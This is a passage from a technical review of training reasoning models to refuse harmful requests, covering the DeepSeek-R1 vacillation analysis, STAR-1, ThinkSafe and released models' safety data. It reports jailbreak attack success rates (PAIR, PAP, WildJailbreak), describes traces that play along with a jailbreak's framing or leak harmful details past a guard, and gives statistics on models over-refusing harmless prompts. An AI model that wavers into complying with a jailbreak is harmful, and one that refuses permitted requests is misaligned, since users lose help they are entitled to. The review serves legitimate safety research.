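- The trace wavers over whether to provide the harmful content. The team calls this strong vacillation.
- The trace rejects the harmful content but wavers over the harmless packaging, such as a persona or story that the prompt demands. This is weak vacillation.
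- The trace adds details that would help someone do harm, such as the components of a poison.
- The trace and the answer reach different conclusions.

OpenAI's o3 model then labelled the patterns across the dataset. Filtering with ReasoningShield had greatly reduced most of them, but the share of responses with weak vacillation had doubled, from 0.33 to 0.66. In such a trace, the model might decline to explain how to make a bomb, then decide to write the detective scene that the user wanted the explanation for. The response contains nothing dangerous, so there is no reason for a guard to reject it. If a filter removes half of all responses but none with a particular flaw, that flaw becomes twice as common among the rest.

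To test whether weak vacillation was harmful, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter student on sets of 250 examples. Removing all the other patterns from the data worked no better than the guard's filtering alone. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. Apparently, a student that learns to play along with a jailbreak's framing also goes on to provide some of the harmful content.

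These results explain how an unsafe teacher can supply safety data, and where the method breaks down. Suppose a share p of the teacher's responses is sound, and the filter passes a share g of the sound responses and a share b of the flawed ones. The share of flawed examples in the training data is then

$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{(1-p)\,b + p\,g}$$

With p = 0.6, g = 0.9 and b = 0.1 (invented values), 7% of the training examples are flawed. An instruction that raises p to 0.95 reduces this to 0.6%. The teacher's usual behaviour therefore matters little if the instruction and the filter are good. But if the filter cannot detect a flaw, b equals g, the flawed fraction is 1 − p, and the student learns from the flaws that the instruction failed to prevent.

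Only 6.6% of the original responses were free of all five patterns, so stricter filtering would have discarded most of them. Zhang, Loye and colleagues instead changed the instruction used to generate the traces. They first reused the one from *RealSafe-R1*, then wrote a stricter version. It told the model to refuse any request that broke the rules immediately, even a fictional one, not to look for other ways to fulfil it, and to begin the answer with "Sorry" whenever the trace called for refusal. PAIR's average success rate across the four students was 13% with the stricter instruction, compared with 63% with the uninstructed traces.

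### Long, short and template traces

Much of DeepSeek-R1's wavering came from its habit of reconsidering, so the team also tried simpler traces. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without special reasoning training, wrote short traces that briefly assess the request's safety. It also wrote template traces that check the request against eight fixed categories, such as harassment, self-harm and privacy, and give a verdict for each. A final dataset has an empty trace followed by one stock refusal.

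The table gives means over the four students (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B). The attack column averages results on plain harmful questions, PAIR, and PAP, which rewrites a request to make it persuasive. The reasoning column averages scores on MATH500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, and the length column gives the average number of tokens for the harmful training examples.

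| Training traces | Length | Successful attacks | Reasoning | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 58.8% | 64.8 | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no instruction | 566 | 40.8% | 64.0 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, RealSafe instruction | 435 | 11.5% | 65.1 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, stricter instruction | 397 | 5.7% | 62.7 | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o, short | 155 | 6.8% | 63.7 | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, template | 176 | 4.2% | 64.1 | 9.4% |
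| Empty trace, stock refusal | 17 | 31.5% | 56.0 | 4.8% |

Short and template traces worked about as well as the best long ones. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found the same basic steps in examples of all three: analysing the request, checking it against the rules and settling on a response. The long traces also considered other readings of the user's intent, such as curiosity, but these rarely changed the verdict. Deciding whether to refuse may take less reasoning than solving a competition problem. However, the test has only 50 harmful questions, so one more successful attack changes a score by two percentage points, and the small differences among the best datasets mean little.

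The traces still needed some reasoning. With empty traces, the 7-billion-parameter student was no safer than before training. When it failed to detect the harm, it wrote an ordinary trace and complied. Qwen3-14B became very safe, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 63.9 to 25.9, and the 32-billion-parameter student's MATH500 score fell from 92.2 to 52.2. The very short DirectRefusal traces did similar damage in the safety tax experiment.

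The short and long traces differ both in length and in the model that wrote them. To separate the two effects, the team changed the models that wrote the traces for the 7-billion-parameter student. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced DeepSeek-R1 for the long traces, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o for the short ones.

| Instruction | Writer | Successful attacks | Reasoning | Over-refusal |
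|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0% | 58.8 | 2.7% |
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0% | 60.3 | 8.0% |
| Stricter | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 58.9 | 6.7% |
| Stricter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.7% | 58.3 | 13.3% |
| Short trace | GPT-4o | 7.3% | 59.7 | 12.0% |
| Short trace | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.7% | 59.0 | 8.0% |

When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces, the stricter instruction lowered the attack success rate by 31 points. Changing the writer under the same instruction changed the rate by seven or eight points. Reasoning scores stayed within about two points across writers, even though DeepSeek trained this student on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and the other three writers come from different companies. In this experiment, using an unfamiliar writer did not necessarily lower reasoning scores much. The experiment included no traces by the student itself, so it compares external teachers only with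 one another.

The 100 harmless examples also greatly reduced over-refusal. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter student's attack success rate fell below about 2%, but its over-refusal rate rose as high as 54.7%, depending on the kind of trace. This supports RealSafe-R1's explanation for its over-refusal. The low rates in the tables may understate over-refusal, though, because the 100 prompts came from XSTest, and over-refusal was measured on that collection's remaining 150 safe prompts.

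When Zhang, Loye and colleagues ran the published RealSafe-R1-7B on those 150 prompts, it refused 36.0% of them, far below the 88.8% in its developers' own test on all 250. The two teams used different evaluation set-ups, and the size of the gap suggests that over-refusal rates should not be compared across papers. In the 150-prompt test, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on 1,000 traces written under the same RealSafe instruction, plus the harmless examples, refused only 5.3%. However, attacks on the student succeeded 14.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for RealSafe-R1-7B.

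### Safety traces in released models

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model trained on more than 1.4 million prompts, including safety-focused ones. OpenAI's o3-mini generated all the traces and answers for these prompts. Phi-4-reasoning therefore learned its safety reasoning from an external teacher, though one from the o-series, which OpenAI had trained by deliberative alignment.

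NVIDIA's recent models follow the pattern of instructing a model and then filtering its responses. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company wrapped unsafe prompts in text that encourages a safe response, then filtered the results with a content-safety classifier. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds an explicit response policy, which specifies whether to offer support such as a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer only the benign part of a request. A concise trace first identifies why the request may be unsafe and what limits apply, and the answer follows from it. These traces resemble the short ones that worked well in the GPT-4o experiments.

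Developers also pass safety data from one model to the next. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses 4,000 safety examples from Nemotron 3 Nano, and Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) lists public safety datasets such as WildGuard and Think-in-Safety alongside the company's own examples. Any flaw that survived the original filtering can spread to models whose developers never used the model that generated the data.

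*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, gives the fullest account. For supervised fine-tuning, the institute reused safety prompts from its earlier Tülu 3 project and had DeepSeek-R1 write the traces and answers. The 7-billion-parameter model's data includes 89,642 such prompts, about 4% of the total, drawn from WildJailbreak and two other collections. The filters removed incomplete traces, heavy repetition, mentions of other developers and Chinese political values, but none of the listed steps checks whether a response is safe. This omission is notable given what Zhang, Loye and colleagues found in unfiltered DeepSeek-R1 traces.

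A second stage used DPO. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, including those for nearly 12,000 safety prompts. The institute chose this pairing because the larger model is generally more capable. It did not judge which response in each pair was safer.

The 32-billion-parameter model scored 64.8 on the institute's safety tests after fine-tuning, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Extending the reinforcement learning to 2,300 steps produced Olmo 3.1, which scored 83.6. The reinforcement learning covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety data, yet extending it raised the safety score far more than DPO, which did include safety prompts.

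## STAR-1: a thousand policy-based traces from DeepSeek-R1

The RealSafe-R1 team gave up on written policies because DeepSeek-R1 sometimes assigned a request to a lenient category and so avoided the stricter rules. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, kept the policies but had GPT-4o categorize the requests instead, then gave DeepSeek-R1 only the rules for the chosen categories. They selected 1,000 of roughly 41,000 traces because earlier work had found that about a thousand very good examples can be enough to teach a model to reason about mathematics.

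### From 529,816 requests to 1,000

The team pooled 529,816 requests from 18 public datasets. The two largest are WildJailbreak, with about 261,000 requests, and BeaverTails, with about 185,000. The paper calls all the requests harmful, but 261,000 is nearly all of WildJailbreak, so the total must include that dataset's harmless prompts.

Three passes then removed near-duplicates by comparing runs of five to eight words, then word frequencies, then embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. The same passes removed requests that closely resembled the test questions. This was necessary because WildJailbreak supplies some of the test prompts, but training and test prompts can still share jailbreak tactics. The three passes left 40,961 requests.

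GPT-4o assigned each request to one or more of eight categories: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. Harmless and disputed requests went into a ninth category, "Other", which the team left out. Each of the eight has its own policy, with one objective and three rules, which draws on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Under the privacy policy, for instance, the model must refuse to reveal personal information, mask any that appears in the conversation, and otherwise give only public details that identify nobody.

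DeepSeek-R1 wrote a trace and an answer for each request with the relevant policies in its prompt. GPT-4o then marked each result from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

- **Safety:** the trace and the answer are both helpful, honest and harmless.
- **Relevance:** the trace applies only the rules that fit the request, and refers to their content as well as their names.
- **Reasoning:** the trace is logical and agrees with the answer.

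Only 2,368 examples, or 5.8%, received full marks on all three. Unlike a safety guard, GPT-4o could also mark down a trace that wavers without revealing anything dangerous. But Wang and colleagues report no comparison of these marks with human ones.

The last step evened out the sources and categories. Each remaining example x gets a discard probability

$$P_{\text{discard}}(x) = p_s\,p_c$$

where p_s is the share of the current examples that come from the same source as x, and p_c is the share in the same category. If either share is below the average for sources or categories, the discard probability is 0 instead.

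Suppose that 2,000 examples remain, with 600 from BeaverTails and 500 about crime (the numbers are invented). With 18 sources and eight categories, the average source share is about 0.056 and the average category share is 0.125. A BeaverTails example about crime has p_s = 0.30 and p_c = 0.25, both above average, so its value is 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. A crime example from a source with 200 examples gets 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. A BeaverTails example about self-harm, a category with only 100 examples, has p_c = 0.05, which is below average, so its value is 0 and it stays.

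The procedure uses the discard probability to rank examples rather than to draw them at random. It always removes an example with the highest value, here one of the BeaverTails examples about crime, then recalculates the shares and repeats. After 1,368 removals, 1,000 examples were left. They are still unevenly spread because some categories initially had few examples with full marks.

UCSC-VLAA, the research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz that led the project, has published the larger set of 41,000 traces as well as the final 1,000, so other teams can try a different filter.

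### What the policy adds to a trace

STAR-1 prompted DeepSeek-R1 to check its proposed answer for compliance, correctness and helpfulness, to cite the relevant parts of the policy, and to think of the policies "as your memory, not as input from the user". As in deliberative alignment, the training example omits the policy, so the student learns from a trace that cites text it isn't given.

In one example, a user wants to find out where witnesses live or work in order to threaten them. DeepSeek-R1 notes that this is serious, picks out the policy on harassment, and cites Section 1, which requires it to refuse requests to attack or threaten people. It considers adding a line about respect for privacy, concludes that no version of the request is safe to help with, and declines. DeepSeek-R1 might well have refused without a policy, but the policy adds a named rule and an explicit step from the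 request to that rule.

However, the rule in the trace differs slightly from the one in the policy. Section 1 of the harassment policy covers refusing to write hateful or harassing content, such as an insult aimed at a protected group. The privacy policy, which forbids finding someone's address, fits the request better. The student is trained only on DeepSeek-R1's loose version of the rule, so it can learn only that version.

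Wang and colleagues, like OpenAI, want the student to recall the relevant policy when it answers a user. In their illustration, a user requests a deceptive email to steal banking details, and the trained student reasons that the request violates its privacy policy and that rule 1 requires a refusal. They report no test of how often or how accurately the students recall a rule.

The students probably remember the policies' rules for refusing much better than the rules that allow help. In six of the eight policies the first rule is to refuse, so a student sees that pattern repeatedly. The rules that allow help, for example with a factual account of a historical battle or an academic discussion of hate speech, seldom apply to the 1,000 training requests. The team chose those requests for being plainly harmful, so the student has little chance to learn when to help.

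### Safety and reasoning after training

STAR-1 fine-tunes all the weights of five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on its thousand traces. Training runs for five epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 128, which comes to 40 weight updates. The 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes to train on eight NVIDIA A5000s, workstation graphics cards that are not the most powerful available.

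Llama Guard judged the responses to four sets of harmful prompts: StrongREJECT, disguised requests from WildJailbreak, direct requests from JBB-Behaviors, and toxic requests from real chatbot conversations in WildChat. The reasoning average covers AIME 2024, MATH500, GPQA, the programming test HumanEval, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Scores before and after training are percentages.

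| Student | Safe responses, average | Safe responses, WildJailbreak | Reasoning, average | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8 → 90.3 | 53.2 → 84.8 | 44.2 → 43.0 | 34.5 → 33.2 |
| 7B | 45.4 → 93.3 | 50.0 → 87.6 | 60.4 → 57.4 | 49.3 → 49.8 |
| 8B | 55.7 → 94.6 | 53.2 → 92.8 | 56.3 → 55.2 | 49.2 → 49.5 |
| 14B | 64.5 → 95.6 | 60.0 → 92.8 | 70.2 → 68.8 | 65.5 → 65.9 |
| 32B | 68.4 → 96.1 | 58.4 → 93.6 | 74.8 → 76.1 | 70.0 → 71.2 |

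Across the five students, the average safe rate rose from 54.0 to 94.0 and the average reasoning score fell from 61.2 to 60.1. The paper's abstract gives these changes as "40%" and "1.1%", but both are percentage points. In relative terms, the safe rate rose by 74% and the reasoning score fell by 1.8%.

The smaller students gained most, mainly because they started lower. All five were 8 to 13 points safer than ordinary chat models of the same size and family, such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other teams have since reported weaker results for STAR-1 in their own tests.

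Part of the small loss in reasoning is probably noise. Each model attempted each of the 30 AIME problems only once, yet AIME makes up a fifth of the average. The 1.5-billion-parameter student solved two fewer AIME problems after training, and its average without AIME stayed at about 48. On MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions, no student's score changed by more than 1.3 points. The programming results are more concerning, because HumanEval scores fell by 3.6 to 5.5 points for the 7-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter students, though the 32-billion-parameter student gained 7.4 points.

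These losses are much smaller than those in the safety tax experiment by Huang and colleagues, which also used full fine-tuning and five passes over 1,000 examples, so this kind of training does not have to cause large losses. But all five STAR-1 students had an advantage because they had originally learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The new traces came from the same model and contained its usual phrases, such as "Okay, so" and "Hmm". A student from another model family might have had more to relearn. Xie and colleagues later tried having the student rewrite STAR-1's traces before training on them.

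### Does the policy or the filter do the work?

To find out what made STAR-1 effective, Wang and colleagues trained the two smallest students on four datasets: STAR-1 itself, the full 40,000 examples from SafeChain, a random 1,000 of those, and a "medium" set. The medium set had 1,000 examples from the same pool of 41,000 as STAR-1, with an average score of 7.7.

| Training data | Safe, 1.5B | Reasoning, 1.5B | Safe, 7B | Reasoning, 7B |
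|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 60.4 |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 40.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| STAR-1, medium marks | 76.0 | 41.6 | 83.9 | 57.7 |
| STAR-1, full marks | 90.3 | 43.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 |

With the same number of examples, STAR-1 made the students 25.2 points safer on average than SafeChain did. The medium set beat a random 1,000 examples from SafeChain by 13.4 points. Wang and colleagues credit the policy-based reasoning for this.

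That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Every STAR-1 example starts from a harmful prompt, but more than half of SafeChain's start from harmless ones, so a student trained on 1,000 SafeChain examples sees fewer than half as many harmful requests. The full DeepSeek-R1 also wrote STAR-1's traces, while a distilled 70-billion-parameter model wrote SafeChain's. A fair test of the policy would have DeepSeek-R1 respond to the same requests with and without it. RealSafe-R1 shows that a short general instruction to DeepSeek-R1 can also produce very effective refusals, so the policy may explain less of the gap than the paper suggests.

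The evidence for the filter is better. The full-mark and medium sets use the same writer, policies and pool of requests, and training on the full-mark set gave scores 14.3 points higher for the smaller student and 9.4 higher for the larger. But the medium set consists of weaker examples, and the team did not train on 1,000 random examples from its own pool, so the benefit of filtering over random selection remains unknown. The larger student's reasoning scores were nearly the same with the two sets, at 57.4 and 57.7, which suggests that stricter filtering mostly improves safety.

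### Reasoning models and chat models

A further experiment trained three reasoning models and three ordinary chat models, which answer without a trace, on both the full STAR-1 dataset and a version with only the answers. The table gives average safe rates.

| Model | Before training | Traces and answers | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
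| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

Without the traces, the reasoning models lost 18.5 points of safety on average, and the smallest lost 36.2. The chat models instead gained more without the traces (14.3 points) than with them (10.7). Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are better suited to this kind of data. They suspect that the unfamiliar reasoning style causes catastrophic forgetting in chat models, in which new training overwrites what they had learned about safety.

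However, the chat models did learn from the traces, and ended up about as safe as the reasoning models. They were safer still when trained on answers alone. A simpler explanation is that each kind of model learns best from examples in its own format. A reasoning model trained on answers alone still writes a trace first and may then comply with a harmful request, as the 7-billion-parameter student did after Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained it on empty traces. Some of the chat models' extra safety could also be over-refusal, which this comparison did not measure.

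### Over-refusal and a partial remedy

STAR-1 contains no harmless requests, and its students refuse too much. On XSTest's safe prompts, two of them averaged 68.9 on a scale that gives one point for full compliance, half a point for a partial refusal and nothing for a full refusal. These two are probably the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, because their safety and reasoning averages match. In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested those two models before any safety training, and they scored 94.4 and 96.8, so training on STAR-1 lowered their average by more than 25 points.

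As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the 1,000 harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording. In an example from the instructions, "How to break into a house?" becomes a question about getting into a locked Excel spreadsheet. GPT-4o turned a request for help emailing a virus to a nasty boss into one about emailing the boss a link with security tips. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote traces and answers for the new requests. In the published example, it had no policy to cite this time. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 5 on safety, quality of reasoning and willingness to answer, and 915 received full marks on all three.

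Adding all 915 to the training data raised the XSTest score from 68.9 to 78.1. The safe rate fell from 94.0 to 90.3, and reasoning improved slightly, from 56.3 to 57.2. This recovered only about a third of the lost compliance with harmless requests, even though almost half the training examples were now harmless. Zhang, Loye and colleagues did much better with 100 harmless examples, but theirs came from XSTest itself. The rewritten requests share a sentence structure with harmful ones, while many XSTest prompts use an alarming word in an innocent sense, so training on the first kind may not fully transfer to the second.

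*SafeKey* starts from the combined set of 1,915 examples and adds two training objectives. The first trains the model's internal representations to indicate whether a request is safe. The second hides the request and has the model write the first sentence of its safety judgement using only its own restatement of the request. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, this reduced harmful responses by about seven points across six tests and by nearly ten on the four hardest. However, the 7-billion student's XSTest score fell further, from 77.2 to 70.4. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge responses because they found that Llama Guard 3, the kind of guard model used to score STAR-1, misses too many harmful ones.

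## ThinkSafe: the student writes its own traces

DeepSeek-R1 wrote every trace in STAR-1, and the students that did well after training on them had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. In ThinkSafe, the method by Lee and colleagues, the student writes its own traces without a larger model. The first version of their paper, from early 2026, relied on experiments, and the latest adds a mathematical argument that training a student on its own text should disturb it less than training it on a teacher's.

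### How ThinkSafe makes its data

The method uses the 40,000 prompts in SafeChain, which already carry labels as harmful or benign.

1. The trainer makes a copy of the student and freezes its weights.
2. For each harmful prompt, the copy first reads "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." It then writes one trace and answer.
3. For each benign prompt, the copy writes a trace and answer with no added instruction.
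4. Llama Guard 3 labels every response, and the trainer discards the unsafe ones.
5. The trainer deletes the refusal instruction from the harmful examples, and the student trains on everything that remains.

Deleting the instruction is the same context distillation that OpenAI used in deliberative alignment, but here the student has no policy to learn. Without the instruction, a small student given the request about the neighbour's barking dog might use its trace to compare sedatives. With the instruction, it might write, "Okay, they want to put something in a dog's food. It's not their dog, and it could get sick. I shouldn't help with that." The student gets the verdict from the instruction but has to find the reasons itself. It could also mention the instruction in its trace ("I was told this is harmful"), which makes no sense once the instruction is deleted. A safety guard has no reason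 to reject such a trace.

The benign examples give the student many answers to train on, which RealSafe-R1's data lacked. These answers also match what the student would already write, so training on them keeps it closer to its usual behaviour while the refusals change it.

Training runs for three passes over the data, using LoRA at rank 32 on only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. For Qwen3-0.6B, generating the data took under half an hour on two H100 GPUs and training took 2.6 hours, about a seventh of the time reinforcement learning needed.

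The guard rejected few responses. For harmful prompts, it rejected 4.8% of the responses from Qwen3-0.6B, 3.3% from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.4% from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The rejection rate was high only for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, at 12.9% of its responses to harmful prompts and 11.0% of those to benign ones. The rates may be low partly because SafeChain had kept only prompts that a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered safely five times out of five.

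Lee and colleagues also filtered the data with WildGuard instead of Llama Guard, and the results hardly changed. On Qwen3-4B the safety average was 4.9 with one guard and 5.1 with the other. They take this as a sign that the method does not depend on a particular guard, but replacing a filter that rejects one response in 300 can't make much difference. Llama Guard 3 also scored the harmful-response tests in both cases, so none of the results count the kinds of harm it misses.

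### Why the student needs the instruction

A simpler method would be to let the student respond without instruction and keep its safe responses. Lee and colleagues tried this using SafeChain's five-out-of-five rule, which keeps a prompt only if all five of the student's responses are safe. The probability of keeping a prompt is 0.59 if the student answers it safely 90% of the time, but only 0.002 if it does so 30% of the time. The student therefore trains almost entirely on requests it already refuses.

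A model's refusals can vary widely from prompt to prompt. Jiang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B responded safely in 47.7% of its attempts at 60 StrongREJECT prompts. If every prompt had the same 47.7% chance of a safe response, about 2.5% of them would get five in a row, but 18.3% did. The model consistently refused some requests and consistently answered others, and the rule keeps the ones it consistently refused.

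Training Qwen3-8B on the unsteered data gave a safety average of 21.3, slightly worse than the untrained model's 19.6. ThinkSafe lowered the average to 4.5.

This comparison changes both the steering and the filtering rule, though. ThinkSafe keeps a prompt if its single steered response is safe, while the unsteered version requires all five responses to be safe. If the unsteered version instead kept any prompt with at least one safe response among the five, a prompt that the student answers safely 30% of the time would be kept with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. The data would then include many requests that the student usually gets wrong. The experiment shows that the five-out-of-five rule fails without steering, but not that sampling several of the student's own responses and keeping a safe one would fail.

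The search would take many attempts for some prompts. If the student responds safely one time in a hundred, it needs a hundred attempts on average to produce one usable example. One attempt is usually enough when the student is given the instruction.

### The argument from KL divergence

The mathematical argument treats safety training as a choice of target. Fix one prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the frozen student gives response y without any instruction. Let α be the total probability of its safe responses, as judged by the guard. If the trainer discards the unsafe responses and rescales the rest so that they sum to one, the result is the accepted target:

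$$p^+(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\alpha} \quad \text{for safe } y, \qquad p^+(y) = 0 \quad \text{for unsafe } y$$

Now let r be any distribution over safe responses that the student might train on, whoever wrote them. On safe responses p(y) equals α p⁺(y), so

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = \sum_{y} r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{\alpha\,p^+(y)} = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The log α comes out of the sum because the probabilities in r add up to one. The result is the paper's lemma. Its first term is the same for every safe target and is the minimum divergence from the original student needed to never be unsafe. The second term is any further divergence, which depends on the target and is zero only when r is the accepted target. The safe target closest to the original student is therefore the student's own output with the unsafe part removed.

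Suppose a student gives an unsafe response with probability 0.80 and three safe responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, so α is 0.20. The table compares the accepted target with one from a teacher that strongly prefers C and one from the student under a refusal instruction. All the numbers are invented. KL values are in nats (natural logarithms).

| | Student | Accepted target | Teacher target | Steered target |
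|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe response A | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Safe response B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Safe response C | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Unavoidable KL | – | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Excess KL | – | 0 | 2.04 | 0.06 |

The teacher's excess is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.75) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.20) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.04. Nearly all of it comes from response C, which the student rarely writes. Generating more data from the same teacher would not reduce the excess. The guard would not reduce it either, because C is safe.

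Steering also changes the target, though much less in this case. An earlier version of the paper assumed that the instruction multiplies the probability of every safe response by the same factor, which would leave the target unchanged. The latest version replaces that assumption with a bound. Let π(y) be the probability of response y under the instruction, and let w(y) = π(y)/p(y) be how much the instruction boosts it. Let V be the variance of w after dividing it by its average over the accepted target. Then the excess KL from steering is at most log(1 + V).

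In the table, the rescaled boosts are 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for A, 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 for B and 0.10/0.05 = 2 for C. Their variance V is 0.13, so the bound on the excess is ln 1.13, or about 0.12. The actual excess is about half that. If the instruction boosts all safe responses equally, V is zero and the steered and accepted targets are the same.

The theorem compares whole training sets. Let λ be the share of harmful prompts. Write G_b and G_h for the teacher's average excess on benign and harmful prompts, and H for the average excess from steering. ThinkSafe uses no instruction on benign prompts, so it has no excess there. The unavoidable terms cancel, which leaves

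$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{teacher}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{ThinkSafe}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,(G_h - H)$$

ThinkSafe's target is certain to be closer to the student, on average, if

$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,G_h > \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1+V)]$$

where the expectation is over harmful prompts. This can fail. An instruction that pushed the student almost entirely towards C, with a steered target of (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), would have an excess of 2.40, more than the teacher's. Even then, the benign examples might make up for it. With 45% harmful prompts, about the share in SafeChain, a teacher's benign excess of 0.3 nats would be enough. That is very little for a response hundreds of tokens long.

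A lower KL does not by itself guarantee better safety or reasoning. Every target in the table is perfectly safe according to the guard. But if A is a bare refusal and C explains what makes the request dangerous, the student may learn more from the teacher's target about requests it has never seen. The formula measures only distance from the old student, so it penalizes even the changes the student needs.

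Lee and colleagues also derive what a student would retain if it learned its target well. Suppose the trained student ends up δ nats from the target. The probability of an unsafe response is then at most 1 − e^(−δ), and this holds for a teacher's target as much as for the student's own. On a benign prompt, any score between 0 and 1, such as whether the answer is correct, can change by at most

$$1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

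With α = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, this allows a change of 11 percentage points, so the guarantee is loose even when training goes very well. It also covers only prompts like those in the training data. SafeChain's benign prompts are harmless requests from WildJailbreak, while the reasoning tests are mostly mathematics. The team acknowledges that the analysis does not prove that real training gets close to its target or that the protection carries over to other kinds of prompt.

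The theory fits the finding that students predict their own traces more easily than a teacher's, but experiments must determine whether this makes for a better student.

### Results on Qwen3 and DeepSeek students

Each cell below gives the safety average (lower is better), then the reasoning average (higher is better). The safety average combines three harmful-response rates with over-refusal on XSTest. All figures come from Lee and colleagues, who retrained the earlier methods.

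| Student | Untrained | SafeChain | STAR-1 | SafeKey | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 45.3 / 42.0 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 / 64.9 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 | 30.7 / 62.7 | 17.4 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 17.3 / 75.9 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 17.3 / 78.9 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
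| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 / 53.8 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 45.8 / 51.9 | 42.2 / 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 / 69.2 | 38.0 / 69.3 | 38.0 / 68.2 | 33.0 / 67.9 | 29.5 / 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 20.9 / 62.9 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

ThinkSafe gave the best safety average on six of the seven students, and it never lowered the reasoning average by more than a point. None of its students refused more than 6.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate fell from 38.2% to 9.6% on HarmBench and from 43.0% to 7.5% on WildJailbreak.

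The exception is R1-Distill-8B, where STAR-1 was safer than ThinkSafe (13.59 against 19.09) but reasoned worse (64.51 against 67.57). The safety average understates STAR-1's lead on harmful requests. The STAR-1 student responded harmfully to 3.5% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 26.5% for ThinkSafe's, but it also refused 12.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe's. A developer mainly worried about harmful answers would have good reason to prefer the teacher's traces for this model.

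SafeChain is the closest match to ThinkSafe among the baselines, because both use the same prompts and three passes over the data. ThinkSafe made every student safer than SafeChain did, by 4 to 27 points. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) retested both and also ranked ThinkSafe above SafeChain on safety and reasoning.

SafeChain's results on Qwen3 are very bad, however. Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 4.5% of StrongREJECT prompts before training on SafeChain and to 39.0% afterwards. The distilled 70-billion-parameter model that wrote SafeChain's traces gave unsafe responses to about 45% of those prompts. The larger Qwen3 students were much safer than this teacher before training, and they seem to have learned its unsafe behavior even from filtered traces. The teacher also wrote its traces without a refusal instruction. Outperforming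 SafeChain is a real result but a rather easy one, and a fairer comparison of trace writers would give them all the same instruction.

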